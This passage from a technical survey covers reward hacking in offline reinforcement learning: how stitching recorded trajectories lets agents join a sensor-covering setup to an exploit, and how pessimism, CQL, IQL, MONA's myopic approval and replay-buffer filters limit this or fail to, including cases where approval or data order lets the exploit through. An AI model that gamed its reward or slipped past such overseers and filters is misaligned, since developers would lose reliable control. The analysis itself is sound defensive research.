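**Simulating new trajectories.** Zhou and colleagues train two models on the dataset, one that imitates the recorded behaviour and one that predicts the next state and reward. They run the first model in the environment simulated by the second, keep the trajectories whose predicted return is higher than any in the data, and train a return-conditioned policy on them. On the three robot tasks where Decision Transformer scored zero, this method succeeded in 48 to 68 percent of trials.

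In the example, the imitator takes the setup in half its runs from s0 and exploits on one in six visits to w, so one simulated run in twelve contains the whole exploit. These runs return 2.9, less than the 3 that agents earned when they started in w, so the filter happens to reject them all. If the engineer compared returns only among episodes from the same starting state, the filter would keep the exploits and discard the honest runs.

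### Joined trajectories that an engineer can read

Explicit stitching methods add joined trajectories to the dataset before a learner trains on it. *DiffStitch* (2024) connects the end of a low-reward trajectory to the beginning of a high-reward one. It estimates how many steps the connection needs, generates the states in between with a diffusion model, and uses other networks to fill in the actions and rewards. It then discards the connection if its states differ too much from those that a learned model of the environment predicts.

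With the added trajectories, Decision Transformer's average score on nine simulated movement datasets rose from 73.1 to 76.1. The gain was larger with less data. On two datasets cut to a fifth of their size, the average rose from 69 to about 84. When the researchers trained on only the generated data for one dataset, scores fell almost to zero, so these trajectories can supplement real experience but not replace it.

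*ASTRO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures the distance between states in steps, as Baek and colleagues do. It chooses a target that the agent can reach in a fixed number of steps and generates actions to get there. It then simulates those actions and corrects them using any deviation from the planned route. Adding the resulting trajectories to the training data raised the average score across several learning algorithms on OGBench by 9.68 points, or 32.7 percent.

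Neither method checks whether a joined trajectory gets its reward by doing the intended task. DiffStitch's filter tests only whether the environment would allow the connection, so a working exploit passes. DiffStitch also deliberately extends trajectories towards high rewards, so it tends to favour segments that get high reward through an exploit.

More generally, none of these repairs can tell an exploit from a legitimate combination. Any change that lets a learner combine good segments from different trajectories also lets it combine a setup with an exploit, unless some other feature, such as the separate time steps in the method of Liu and colleagues, happens to prevent that join. But the repairs differ from Q-learning in what they leave for an engineer to inspect:

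| Method | Trace of a join |
| --- | --- |
| Q-learning | A high value for the setup |
| Goal swapping | A training example whose goal comes from another trajectory |
| Relabelled returns | A label that exceeds the return the agent actually received |
| Simulated trajectories | A complete trajectory with its predicted return |
| DiffStitch and ASTRO | A complete trajectory with a generated connection |

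After relabelling, the fifty setup episodes carry a label of 2.9 although their actual return was −0.1, so a search for such gaps would find all of them. The search would not show what the agent is supposed to do in w to earn the difference, but a complete generated trajectory does. An engineer who sorted the generated trajectories by return would see the agent cover the sensor and then collect the reward, and could delete that trajectory before training. Legitimate improvements would also rank high, so someone would still have to judge which rewards are deserved.

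This inspection covers only the joins that the method recorded. *DiffStitch* and *ASTRO* also train value learners on their enlarged datasets, and a value learner can make further, unrecorded joins during training. The inspection would be more complete if the final learner could hardly stitch at all, as with imitation of the best trajectories or a Decision Transformer that reads the full history. Most of the joins would then be in the dataset, where an engineer can read them.

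## Errors in learned values and the effect of pessimism

In the 110 episodes, Q-learning's value of 2.9 for the setup was accurate because the exploit existed and gave a reward of 3. Bootstrapping can also assign a high value to an exploit that doesn't exist, if the estimated value of the next state is wrong.

### The highest of several wrong estimates

Suppose a setup has a reward of −0.1 and leads to a state with ten possible actions, none of which earns any reward. All ten are worth 0, but the learner has little data, so its estimates have independent standard normal errors. The average of the ten estimates will be close to 0, but Q-learning uses the highest, which has an expected value of about 1.54. On average it values the setup at about 1.44, more than the 1 for honest work, so the agent will often take the setup even though no exploit follows it.

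The bias grows with the number of actions, from about 0.56 for two to 2.51 for a hundred. It also adds up along a route, so if the agent passes through three such states in a row, each with its own estimation errors, the value at the start is too high by about 4.6.

The maximum also favours actions that the data cover poorly. If rewards are noisy, an estimate based on one reward has a typical error ten times as large as one based on a hundred, so it is more likely to be the highest by chance. The problem is worse for actions that never occur in the data, because a neural network still assigns them values. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* that errors for such actions often lead to overestimation, since the policy is chosen to maximise the estimated value.

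Bista presents Double DQN as a way to reduce this bias. One network picks the action and another estimates its value. If their errors were independent, the expected value in the example would be 0. In practice the second network is usually an older copy of the first, so their errors are related and some bias remains. Kostrikov and colleagues instead train two networks and use the lower of their two estimates for each action. If the errors were independent, this would reduce the expected maximum from 1.54 to about 0.67. The setup would then be worth 0.57 on average, and the agent would usually stay honest.

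### States that only look alike

More data reduces random errors but doesn't correct a false join, where the network treats two states as the same even though different outcomes are possible from each. Suppose the exploit works when a cloth covers the sensor but not when a box does. If the network doesn't distinguish the cloth from the box, it passes the exploit's value of 3 back to placing a box. More episodes with cloths would only reinforce that estimate.

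An agent that can still act will discover the mistake when it places the box, tries the exploit and receives no reward. If it learns only from new experience, with a step size of 0.1, ten failures reduce the exploit's estimated value from 3 to about 1.05. The setup is then worth 0.95, and the agent goes back to honest work. Overestimates tend to correct themselves because they lead the agent to try the overvalued action. Underestimates can last much longer, since the agent avoids the action and gets no new evidence about it.

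As in the earlier case of the faulty sensor, an offline learner can't make this correction, and the first failure comes after deployment. The agent then covers the sensor without gaining anything, which could itself be harmful.

Further experience protects only against exploits that the agent wrongly expects to work. If an exploit does work, each attempt earns the predicted reward, so the agent has no reason to change its estimate.

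### Errors over long chains of updates

One-step bootstrapping moves value back one step at a time, and each update can add an error. If every update adds 0.01, the error after 512 steps is 5.12, which is more than the entire reward for the exploit. With 64-step targets, value moves back the same 512 steps in eight updates, and the error is 0.08.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* with a combination lock, a row of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They trained one version of DQN with one-step targets and another with 64-step targets, on rows of 256 to 4,096 states. The one-step version's performance fell faster as the rows got longer.

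Both versions fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. An engineer who monitored only the fit to the targets would not notice this. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

Park and colleagues also trained standard offline methods on up to a billion recorded steps in four difficult simulated robot tasks. All of the methods failed completely at one task, arranging eight cubes. Networks with up to 591 million parameters were not enough either. Training targets that spanned more steps often helped a good deal. So did SHARSA, a method that first chooses a subgoal many steps ahead and then works out how to reach it. Counting a close variant, it was the only method with real success on all four tasks, though no method reached 100 percent on all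 of them.

These results suggest that one-step methods will often miss or misvalue an exploit whose reward comes hundreds of steps after its setup. Discounting also lowers the value of such exploits. With γ = 0.99, the exploit in the example is worth setting up only if the reward arrives within 99 steps. But errors over long chains also affect legitimate tasks, so engineers have good reason to reduce them.

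Longer targets do not necessarily help with a stitched exploit, because they can run past w into the recorded tidying, as the two-step target did earlier. If the recorded setup takes 200 steps to reach w, only a 64-step target that happens to end at w picks up the exploit's value. As Park and colleagues acknowledge, such methods implicitly assume that the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short segments, and here it isn't. SHARSA is also limited by learning values for the recorded behaviour instead of the best behaviour. A version of it that used rewards would value w at 0.5 in the 110 episodes, and the agent would stay honest.

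### Dividing the route in two

Divide-and-conquer methods shorten the chain by splitting the route from a state s to a goal g at a state in between and combining the values of the two halves. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a button puzzle, where the method succeeded in 97 percent of trials, compared with 47 percent for Monte Carlo and 19 percent for one-step TD. In a very large maze, the method and Monte Carlo both reached 79 percent, while one-step TD reached 3 percent.

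The rule can in principle join different trajectories, because the intermediate state can come from anywhere. But when Park, Oberai and colleagues chose intermediate states at random, performance fell substantially, because taking the maximum over many candidates selects those with overestimated values. Their practical method therefore uses only states between s and g on the same recorded trajectory.

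Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *GTRL*, show the effect of this restriction. If no recorded trajectory contains s followed by g, the method never produces a target for that pair, so its value changes only through the network's generalisation. A setup and an exploit from different episodes are such a pair. On five benchmark tasks with trajectories cut into short pieces, the method succeeded in only 9.8 percent of trials.

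They also found that the method overestimates routes that depend on luck. In their example, an action leads with equal probability to a state one step from the goal or to a state ten steps away. The method assumes the lucky outcome and values the route as if it took 2 steps, but its true value corresponds to about 6.4. More data don't close this gap. By the same reasoning, the method would value a setup that covered the sensor only half the time as highly as one that always worked.

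To fix both problems, *GTRL* brings back one-step TD. It adds a one-step target for every pair of state and goal, including goals from other trajectories, and keeps the combination of halves where a single trajectory supports it. Success on the five tasks rose to 35.2 percent. Removing the goals from other trajectories lowered success on every task tested, by up to 60.6 percentage points.

A method like this could in principle learn an exploit whose reward comes many steps later, since it can cover long stretches within a trajectory quickly and use one-step updates to cross between trajectories. However, Chowdhury and colleagues note that unconnected pairs still rely on the one-step updates. Both methods also require someone to specify a goal. Park, Oberai and colleagues leave open whether divide and conquer can work with general rewards, the setting where an agent would find an exploit unprompted.

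### A penalty for rare actions

Most offline methods deal with unreliable estimates through pessimism, which lowers the value of actions that the data cover poorly. A simple form subtracts c/√n from the value of each action in a state, where n is the number of times the action occurs in that state and c sets the strength of the penalty. An action that never occurs there gets the lowest possible value.

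In the 110 episodes, n is 50 for the honest action, 50 for the setup and 10 for the exploit. With the penalty, the two options in s0 are worth:

- honest: 1 − c/√50
- setup: −0.1 + 3 − c/√50 − c/√10

The setup and the honest action are equally common, so their own penalties cancel. Only the exploit's penalty affects the choice, and the agent prefers the setup until c/√10 exceeds 1.9, which requires c above about 6.0. By then the penalty has reduced the value of honest work from 1 to 0.15.

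The data contain both the setup and the exploit, but no recorded agent followed the setup with the exploit. This does not affect the penalty, which is calculated separately for each action in each state. An engineer could instead penalise sequences that never occur in the data, but this would also prevent legitimate stitching.

The threshold depends on how much data there is and how long the exploit takes:

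| Data | The agent turns honest when c exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| The 110 episodes | 6.0 |
| One exploiting episode instead of ten | 1.9 |
| Three setups before the exploit, each recorded 50 times | 2.8 |
| A hundred times as many episodes of every kind | 60 |

Pessimism therefore works best against exploits that are rare or need many steps, and it weakens as the dataset grows.

Pessimism works much better against imaginary exploits. In the earlier example with ten worthless actions, suppose the data contain each action once and the reward noise has a standard deviation of 1. A penalty with c = 1.54 then removes the whole bias on average. With any c between 1.54 and 6.0, the agent ignores the imaginary exploit and still carries out the real one. False joins are harder to remove, because a learner that can't distinguish two states also counts their visits together, which makes the exploit look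 better supported than it is.

### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) doesn't count visits. *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025), which applies it to teams of agents, writes the training loss as

loss = TD loss + α (E_μ[Q] − E_data[Q])

Here μ is a distribution over actions. The extra term lowers the values of actions drawn from μ and raises those of recorded actions, and α sets its strength. In the original paper, *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), μ approximates the policy that would maximise the current values. The method then improves the policy using a lower bound on its value, so a chance overestimate is less likely to lead the policy to a poor action.

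With a table of values, and half the squared error as the TD loss, the loss is lowest when

Q(s, a) = target − α (μ(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1)

where β is the behaviour policy. The penalty therefore depends on how much more often the agent wants to take an action than the recorded agents did. In w, the agent always wants to exploit and the recorded agents did so one time in six, which gives a penalty of 5α. The setup's penalty is α, because half the recorded agents took it. Honest work gains α, since it is in the data but the agent doesn't choose it. The setup wins if 2.9 − 6α is more than 1 + α, so the agent turns honest when α exceeds about 0.27.

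Unlike the count-based threshold, this one doesn't change if the dataset grows and the proportions stay the same. It depends on how unusual exploiting was in w. If exploiting had been common there, the penalty would have been small.

*A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the penalty as falling on state-action pairs that do not appear in the data. By this description, the penalty does not fall on a stitched exploit, because every pair in it appears in the data. Singh and colleagues also used a conservative method to train a robot arm that opened a closed drawer and took out an object, although its training data never showed the whole task.

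*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) combines a conservative penalty with the multi-step targets of Peng's Q(λ). These targets reduce the setup's value to 2.9 − 3λ even without a penalty, so the combination should block the exploit at a lower α than CQL alone. Kim and Oh report that the combined method clearly outperforms one-step methods on standard benchmarks.

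### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, avoids unseen actions altogether. It replaces the maximum with an expectile, a kind of weighted average of the values of recorded actions. For a parameter τ between 0 and 1, the expectile is the number V that minimises

E[ |τ − 1(Q < V)| (Q − V)² ]

where 1(Q < V) is 1 if Q is below V and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5 this is the ordinary average. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest value among the recorded actions. IQL applies the expectile only to the choice of action and averages over chance outcomes in the usual way, because otherwise a lucky transition would look like a good decision.

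For w, with fifty values of 0 and ten of 3, the formula gives

V(w) = 30τ / (50 − 40τ)

The setup is worth more than honest work when V(w) exceeds 1.1, which requires τ above about 0.74. Two common settings, 0.7 and 0.9, lie on either side of this threshold and give the setup values of 0.85 and 1.83. According to *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026), the best τ often depends on the task and dataset, and choosing it without access to the environment is a major difficulty. An engineer who tunes τ only to improve general performance could therefore also determine whether the agent prefers the exploit.

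In longer chains, the first setup beats honest work only at a higher τ. With three setups, and one agent in six continuing at each waypoint, τ must be above about 0.94.

These thresholds assume that the agent always takes the action with the higher value, but IQL trains its policy by imitating the recorded actions, each weighted by exp(β(Q − V)), where β here controls how strongly values matter. Staying close to the data offers little protection when the setup is common in the data. With τ = 0.7 and β = 3, the policy still takes the setup in 39 percent of episodes, because half the recorded agents did and the difference in value is small. Once in w, it exploits almost every time, because the values there are far apart. With τ = 0.9, it completes the exploit in about 92 percent of episodes.

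### The survival instinct

Some experiments suggest that pessimism can protect against flawed rewards much better than these calculations imply. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on deliberately wrong rewards. They replaced the reward in each dataset with zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. They tested five methods, including CQL, IQL and Decision Transformer, on 15 datasets of simulated movement and 15 of robot manipulation.

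One of the tasks was to make a one-legged robot, the hopper, move forward quickly without falling. On one hopper dataset, a pessimistic method called ATAC scored higher with each of the wrong rewards than with the true one. (A score of 100 corresponds to an expert.) The recorded behaviour had scored 44.3, and imitation scored 53.3. Other datasets gave very different results:

| Dataset | Method | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
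| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, medium quality | ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, several policies | ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper, several policies | CQL | 79.7 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | ATAC | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

Li and colleagues attribute the good results to pessimism combined with a positive bias in the data. A sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids states and actions outside the data, even far in the future, which they call a survival instinct. The data has a positive bias when policies that stay inside it happen to perform well. In the hopper data, episodes end when the robot falls, so long episodes are mostly good ones. For the runs with wrong rewards, the researchers also deleted the transitions in which the robot fell, so that falling took the agent outside the data and it could stay inside only by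 continuing to hop.

The half-cheetah cannot end an episode early by falling, so all its episodes have the same length, and staying inside the data is weak evidence of good performance. The second hopper dataset comes from several policies, so there are many ways to stay inside it, some of them bad.

For most methods, the researchers tried four settings on each combination of dataset and reward and kept the one that scored best under the true reward. An engineer who had only a flawed reward could not choose settings this way, so the results might be less useful in practice than they look.

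The formal condition is stricter than the examples suggest. Data have a strong positive bias with respect to a set of possible wrong rewards if, for every reward in the set, all the policies that maximize it while staying inside the data come within a small ε of the best possible true return. Li and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a sufficiently pessimistic learner performs nearly as well as the best policy, whichever of those rewards it receives.

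The 110 episodes do not meet this condition. An agent can stay inside the data by doing honest work, by setting up and tidying, or by setting up and exploiting. If the designers consider the exploit worth 0, the true returns are 1, −0.1 and −0.1, but an agent trained on the flawed reward chooses the exploit. This makes ε equal to 1.1, more than the value of honest work. The survival instinct does not help the agent choose among the three options, because all three stay inside the data.

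The wrong rewards used in the experiments also differ from a reward with an exploit. Zero and random rewards do not direct the agent towards any particular bad behaviour, and a negated reward mostly favours doing the task badly. A reward with an exploit is correct for most behaviour but gives extra reward for one specific sequence. The theorem could cover such a reward only if no policy inside the data can complete the sequence.

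In some tasks, the survival instinct might favour the exploit. A Camera Dropbox run ends when the camera detects a box in the hole, so blocking the camera makes the run longer. Li and colleagues marked a completed goal in their manipulation tasks as a final state where the agent can remain forever, so success counts as survival. They caution that the original tasks, which lack this signal, generally have no positive bias. If an engineer recorded the end of an honest run as an ordinary cut-off, a pessimistic agent could learn to avoid finishing the task.

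Li and colleagues also show that if the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy stays inside them, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably visit only safe states. This is useful when the danger lies in particular states, such as a collision. In a stitched exploit, however, each state may be acceptable by itself, such as one where a technician has covered the sensor for maintenance. To restore the protection, an engineer would have to remove one of the exploit's parts from the data, which requires knowing which part to remove.

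Their advice on data collection contradicts the usual preference for variety. They argue that when the reward is unreliable, a more diverse dataset can make the learned policy worse, because it gives a pessimistic agent more ways to stay inside the data. Greater diversity also increases the chance that one episode contains the setup for an exploit and another contains the exploit itself.

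## Experiments on multi-step exploits and on ways to prevent them

Pessimism does little to prevent an exploit when each of its steps is common in the data. Other researchers have tried to prevent exploits more directly, by limiting how many future steps count in training or by filtering what the agent learns from, and have tested these methods on rewards with known flaws.

### Camera Dropbox at different horizons

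In Camera Dropbox, the exploit is to block the camera and then push both boxes into the hole. The hole is in the bottom left corner of the grid, and the camera points along the bottom row towards it. Starting positions are random, but no box starts at the edge, so the camera's view is always clear at the start and the agent has to block it itself.

In their main version, Farquhar and colleagues do not train the agent on episodes at all. They use value iteration, an algorithm that knows in advance where every action leads and what it earns. It sets all values after the last step to zero and then works backwards:

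V_t(s) ← max_a E[r(s, a) + V_{t+1}(s′)]

After M updates, the values account for M steps of reward, so M is the optimisation horizon. With M = 50, the horizon covers the whole episode, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

With a very short horizon and no other guidance, the agent fails to complete the task. At longer horizons it pushes a single box into the hole, as intended, and at still longer horizons it blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes. The changes are gradual because the boxes start closer to the hole in some episodes than in others. On larger grids, both the intended behaviour and the exploit require longer horizons.

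The researchers also built a version with four semi-translucent boxes, in which the agent needs one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The exploit appeared at longer horizons when the agent needed more boxes. The earlier chain of three setups and an exploit works the same way. Each sweep through the values adds one step to the horizon, so the agent is honest at M = 3 and takes the first setup at M = 4.

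These results show what an agent finds when value can propagate all the way back from the exploit. They don't test stitching, because value iteration uses a complete model of the environment and has no recorded episodes to join. In theory, a tabular Q-learner should find the same exploit if its data cover all the necessary transitions, since it converges to the best policy in the model that the data imply. Farquhar and colleagues did not test this.

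In an appendix, they train a neural network with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common method that improves a policy using fresh episodes. According to the final rates Heath gives from the data they released, the agent trained with ordinary PPO used the exploit in 91.5 percent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. This is not evidence of stitching either, because the agent could carry out the entire exploit within one episode and learn from the return.

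### MONA's one-step horizon

As mentioned earlier, the remedy of Farquhar and colleagues, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), uses a one-step horizon. To make up for the lost foresight, an overseer rates how useful each action seems for the rest of the task. In each state s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. The overseer has to judge the action without observing what it leads to.

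In the 110 episodes, the training target for the setup is then −0.1 plus the overseer's approval of the setup, and the target for honest work is 1 plus the overseer's approval of honest work. Neither target includes the value of w, so the agent would take the setup only if the overseer preferred it to honest work by more than 1.1.

In the version for neural networks, the researchers split each recorded episode into one-step episodes and add the approval to each reward. Each return then covers only one step, so an ordinary policy-gradient method can train on the result unchanged. With PPO, the MONA agent behaved as intended in 99.9 percent of episodes and never used the exploit.

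The overseer in these gridworld experiments was unusually good, because Farquhar and colleagues computed its approval from the values of a policy that was optimal under the intended reward. A real overseer could not look those values up, so they added random noise to the approval to imitate a worse one. Even with a lot of noise, they found a horizon at which the agent did well without exploiting, though it had to be longer than one step. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it exploited less than with very noisy approval. This suggests that the short horizon prevents the exploit and that approval mainly helps the agent do the task well.

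In another experiment, MONA training started from a policy that always used the exploit. The policy unlearned the exploit and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch. This suggests that MONA could also remove an exploit that an agent had stitched together in earlier training, provided the agent can still collect new episodes.

### Performance costs and remaining exploits

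A one-step horizon also blocks useful stitching. Singh and colleagues' robot arm received no reward for opening the drawer, so with MONA it would learn to open it only if the overseer approved.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will almost always earn less reward than ordinary training. Their example is a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder. An overseer who agreed with those players would have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking. They also prove that if the approval comes from the values of an expert policy, MONA earns at least as much reward as the expert.

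A designer can recover some performance with a longer horizon. The M-step version counts the rewards within the horizon and leaves everything later to the overseer. Unlike discounting, this removes rewards beyond the horizon from the objective. A longer horizon usually produces a more capable agent, but not always. In one small example in the paper, an agent with a one-step horizon earns 91 and an agent with a two-step horizon earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps is much worse later.

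MONA also doesn't stop an agent that is already in w from exploiting. Exploiting there takes one step and gives an immediate reward of 3, so the agent will do it unless the overseer prefers tidying by more than 3. Farquhar and colleagues leave single-step exploits to other methods, arguing that these exploits are easier to detect.

An agent can also reach the exploit by accident if a setup happens to earn enough reward within the horizon. For example, in the chain of three setups and an exploit, an agent with a three-step horizon would take the first setup if its reward were 1.2 instead of −0.1, because 1.2 is more than the 1 for honest work. The exploit would then be three steps away, inside the horizon, so the agent would go on to complete it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this possibility prevents them from proving that an M-step horizon rules out all exploits longer than M steps.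 They consider such accidents much less dangerous than exploits the agent plans for.

### How approval can bring the exploit back

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval for an action equals the expected value of the next state under an optimal policy. This is because the immediate reward plus that approval equals the optimal action value, which Q-learning tries to estimate. They present the theorem as evidence that MONA can in principle solve any task.

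However, "optimal" means optimal for the reward in use. Suppose an engineer runs Q-learning on the 110 episodes and uses the learned values as approval. Reaching w gets an approval of 3, so the setup scores 2.9 against 1 for honest work. The agent still looks only one step ahead, but the approval already includes the reward from the stitched exploit.

The values don't even have to come from an optimal policy:

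| Source of the approval | Approval for reaching w | Setup's total | Choice in s0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An overseer who gives the exploit no credit | 0 | −0.1 | honest |
| TD evaluation of the recorded behaviour | 0.5 | 0.4 | honest |
| Values of a policy that is honest in s0 but exploits in w | 3 | 2.9 | setup |
| Q-learning on the flawed reward | 3 | 2.9 | setup |

The policy in the third row passes any test that starts in s0, so an engineer could reasonably trust it as a reference. An engineer who then computed approval from the policy's values could end up with an agent that carries out the whole exploit.

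To avoid this, Farquhar and colleagues advise against basing approval on the outcomes the agent achieves. They describe a range of ways to construct approval. In the safest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves of actions that would help. A riskier way is for the overseer to finish the task in a simulator and use the resulting reward. If the overseer would exploit in w with probability q, perhaps without noticing, the approval for the setup is 3q, so the earlier threshold of about 0.37 for q applies too. At the other end of the range, the overseer plays out the whole episode in the real environment and uses the return, which is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

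Heath tested approval from a learned overseer in Camera Dropbox. Two classifiers predicted how likely the intended behaviour and the exploit were, and the approval was the difference between these predictions. The best run never used the exploit, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9 percent of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that fails most of the time has little opportunity to exploit anything. Training a classifier to predict the exploit also requires knowing what the exploit looks like.

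Human overseers can make mistakes too. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) interviewed Lindner, one of MONA's developers, about what happens if a step that sets up an exploit gets as much approval as honest work. Lindner conceded that training would not discourage that step, so the result would depend on the agent's existing tendencies. But he expects most such steps to look odd enough that people rate them lower, even if they don't recognise the exploit. Filan also raised Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer can wrongly predict how a plan will turn out, in which case approval rewards a bad long-term plan despite the short horizon.

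Lindner's expectation seems less likely to hold for stitched exploits. If agents often pass through the waypoint for legitimate reasons, going there won't look odd to the overseer. For instance, if a robot covers a sensor during maintenance, the overseer has reason to think that covering it is normal.

### Short-sighted learners that still act on future reward

Setting the discount factor to 0 does not always make a learner ignore the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built two small tests for this. The second is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

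| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, like the setup step of an exploit. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5. But a learner with γ = 0 should defect, because defecting always gives a higher immediate reward. The learner fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

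A simple policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, almost always passed with γ = 0. It often failed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best. Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals between replacements. Each learner still optimized only its immediate reward, but population-based training selected learners by their rewards over many steps. A learner that keeps defecting earns −0.5, while a steady cooperator earns 0, so the cooperator gets copied.

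Krueger and colleagues then replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE learner that adjusted the first to maximise its total reward over several steps. This also produced cooperation, but only when the total covered more than one step. Population-based training could fail even when it compared the learners after every step, because a learner's current reward still depends on what it did one step earlier.

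A developer could unintentionally add the same kind of selection to MONA, for example by training twenty agents with a one-step horizon and keeping the one with the highest return over whole episodes. If one of the agents happens to use the exploit, it will probably have the highest return, and the developer will keep it.

Q-learning with γ = 0 sometimes failed even without any selection. The agent could not observe its previous action, so its value estimate for each action averaged over both rows of the table. While the agent cooperates, most of its steps follow another cooperation and earn 0. If it switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 once and then −0.5 repeatedly, so the estimate for defecting falls and the agent switches back. In the failed runs, both estimates stayed at about −0.07.

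This happened in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers gave the agent an artificial memory of defecting after a defection and started it in the state that follows a cooperation. Without such an initialisation, the agent always learned to defect. The failures are therefore a warning, but their rate doesn't estimate how often this would happen in practice. Some of them persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

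The same thing could happen with a covered sensor if the state doesn't record whether the sensor is covered. An agent that covers it regularly would collect high rewards around the same time and could learn to associate covering with reward, even with γ = 0. A one-step horizon is more reliable if the state records all the relevant effects of earlier actions.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to another learner. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the original level in most settings, although small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. With Q-learning, it prevented all the failures. It did not work in their simulation of a news recommender, where the copies developed different audiences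 and a learner could not simply move from one to another.

### Filtering what enters the agent's memory

Another approach keeps the long horizon and controls what the agent learns from. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adds a filter to a value learner with a replay buffer. The learner first trains on data without exploits. It also trains a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action in each state.

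When the agent collects a new transition, the method works as follows:

1. If the reward is close to what the reward model predicts, it stores the transition without a check.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new transition and one without.
3. It runs both resulting policies from the environment's starting states, in a simulator or a learned model, and scores them with the current reward model and action values.
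4. If the policy trained with the transition scores at least as well as the other, it stores the transition. Otherwise it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

The scores use the agent's estimates from before it learned from the new transition. A surprising reward can therefore change what a copy does, but not the estimates used to score the result.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and on three robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo:

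| Task | Flaw in the reward |
| --- | --- |
| Box Moving | A button pays 5, but pressing it repeatedly moves the box the wrong way |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs nothing when no supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes all the tomatoes look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch changes the reward for delivering rocks from −1 to 10 |
| Reacher | Holding the arm in one small region for 15 steps pays 50 |
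| Ant | Hard contact with the ground at high speed pays a bonus |
| HalfCheetah | Running fast with the front of the body very low pays a bonus |

For the gridworlds, the initial data came from versions without the flaw. For the robots, data from random behaviour were enough, because random movements rarely triggered the bonus. The ordinary learners exploited the flaws. In all seven tasks, averaged over ten runs each, the learners with the filter ended up performing about as well under the intended reward as an agent trained on it.

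In Tomato Watering, the method needed a model of the tomatoes' true state so that the bucket could not distort its scores. In the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long with the filter as without it.

A simpler method did nearly as well. The researchers froze the reward model after the initial training, trained the agent on its predictions instead of the observed rewards, and removed the filter. This matched the agent trained on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks. In those five, a reward model from before the exploit appeared would have been sufficient protection. In Absent Supervisor, performance collapsed without the filter. (Tomato Watering was not a fair comparison, because only the filter had access to the true state.)

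Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the scores of both policies are within ε of their true returns, the method rejects every transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. But nothing ensures that ε is small. If the reward model already gives the exploit a high score, the filter does not reject it. Their example is CoastRunners, where the boat also earns reward for hitting targets during ordinary racing.

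### Can the filter catch a harmless setup?

The reward for a setup usually equals the reward model's prediction, so the setup enters the memory without a check. The filter can still catch the exploit when it arrives, because the copies in step 2 are value learners and can stitch the exploit to a setup already in memory.

Suppose the agent has recorded honest work, the setup, and tidying, and its reward model predicts 0 for exploiting in w. It then exploits for the first time and receives 3. The copy trained with this transition stitches it to the setup, and so learns to take the setup and then exploit. The reward model scores that plan at −0.1 and honest work at 1, so the filter rejects the exploit.

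The order of the data matters, however:

| Already in memory | New transition | What happens | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| honest, setup, tidy | exploit | One copy learns the full exploit and scores −0.1 against 1 | reject |
| honest | exploit | Neither copy knows a way from s0 to w, so both are honest and score 1 | store |
| honest, exploit | setup | The reward is as expected, so there is no check | store |

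If the exploit comes first, the filter stores both parts and the learner can join them. By then, checking the setup would not help, because the reward model has also learned from the exploit. The model would score the full plan at 2.9 and approve it.

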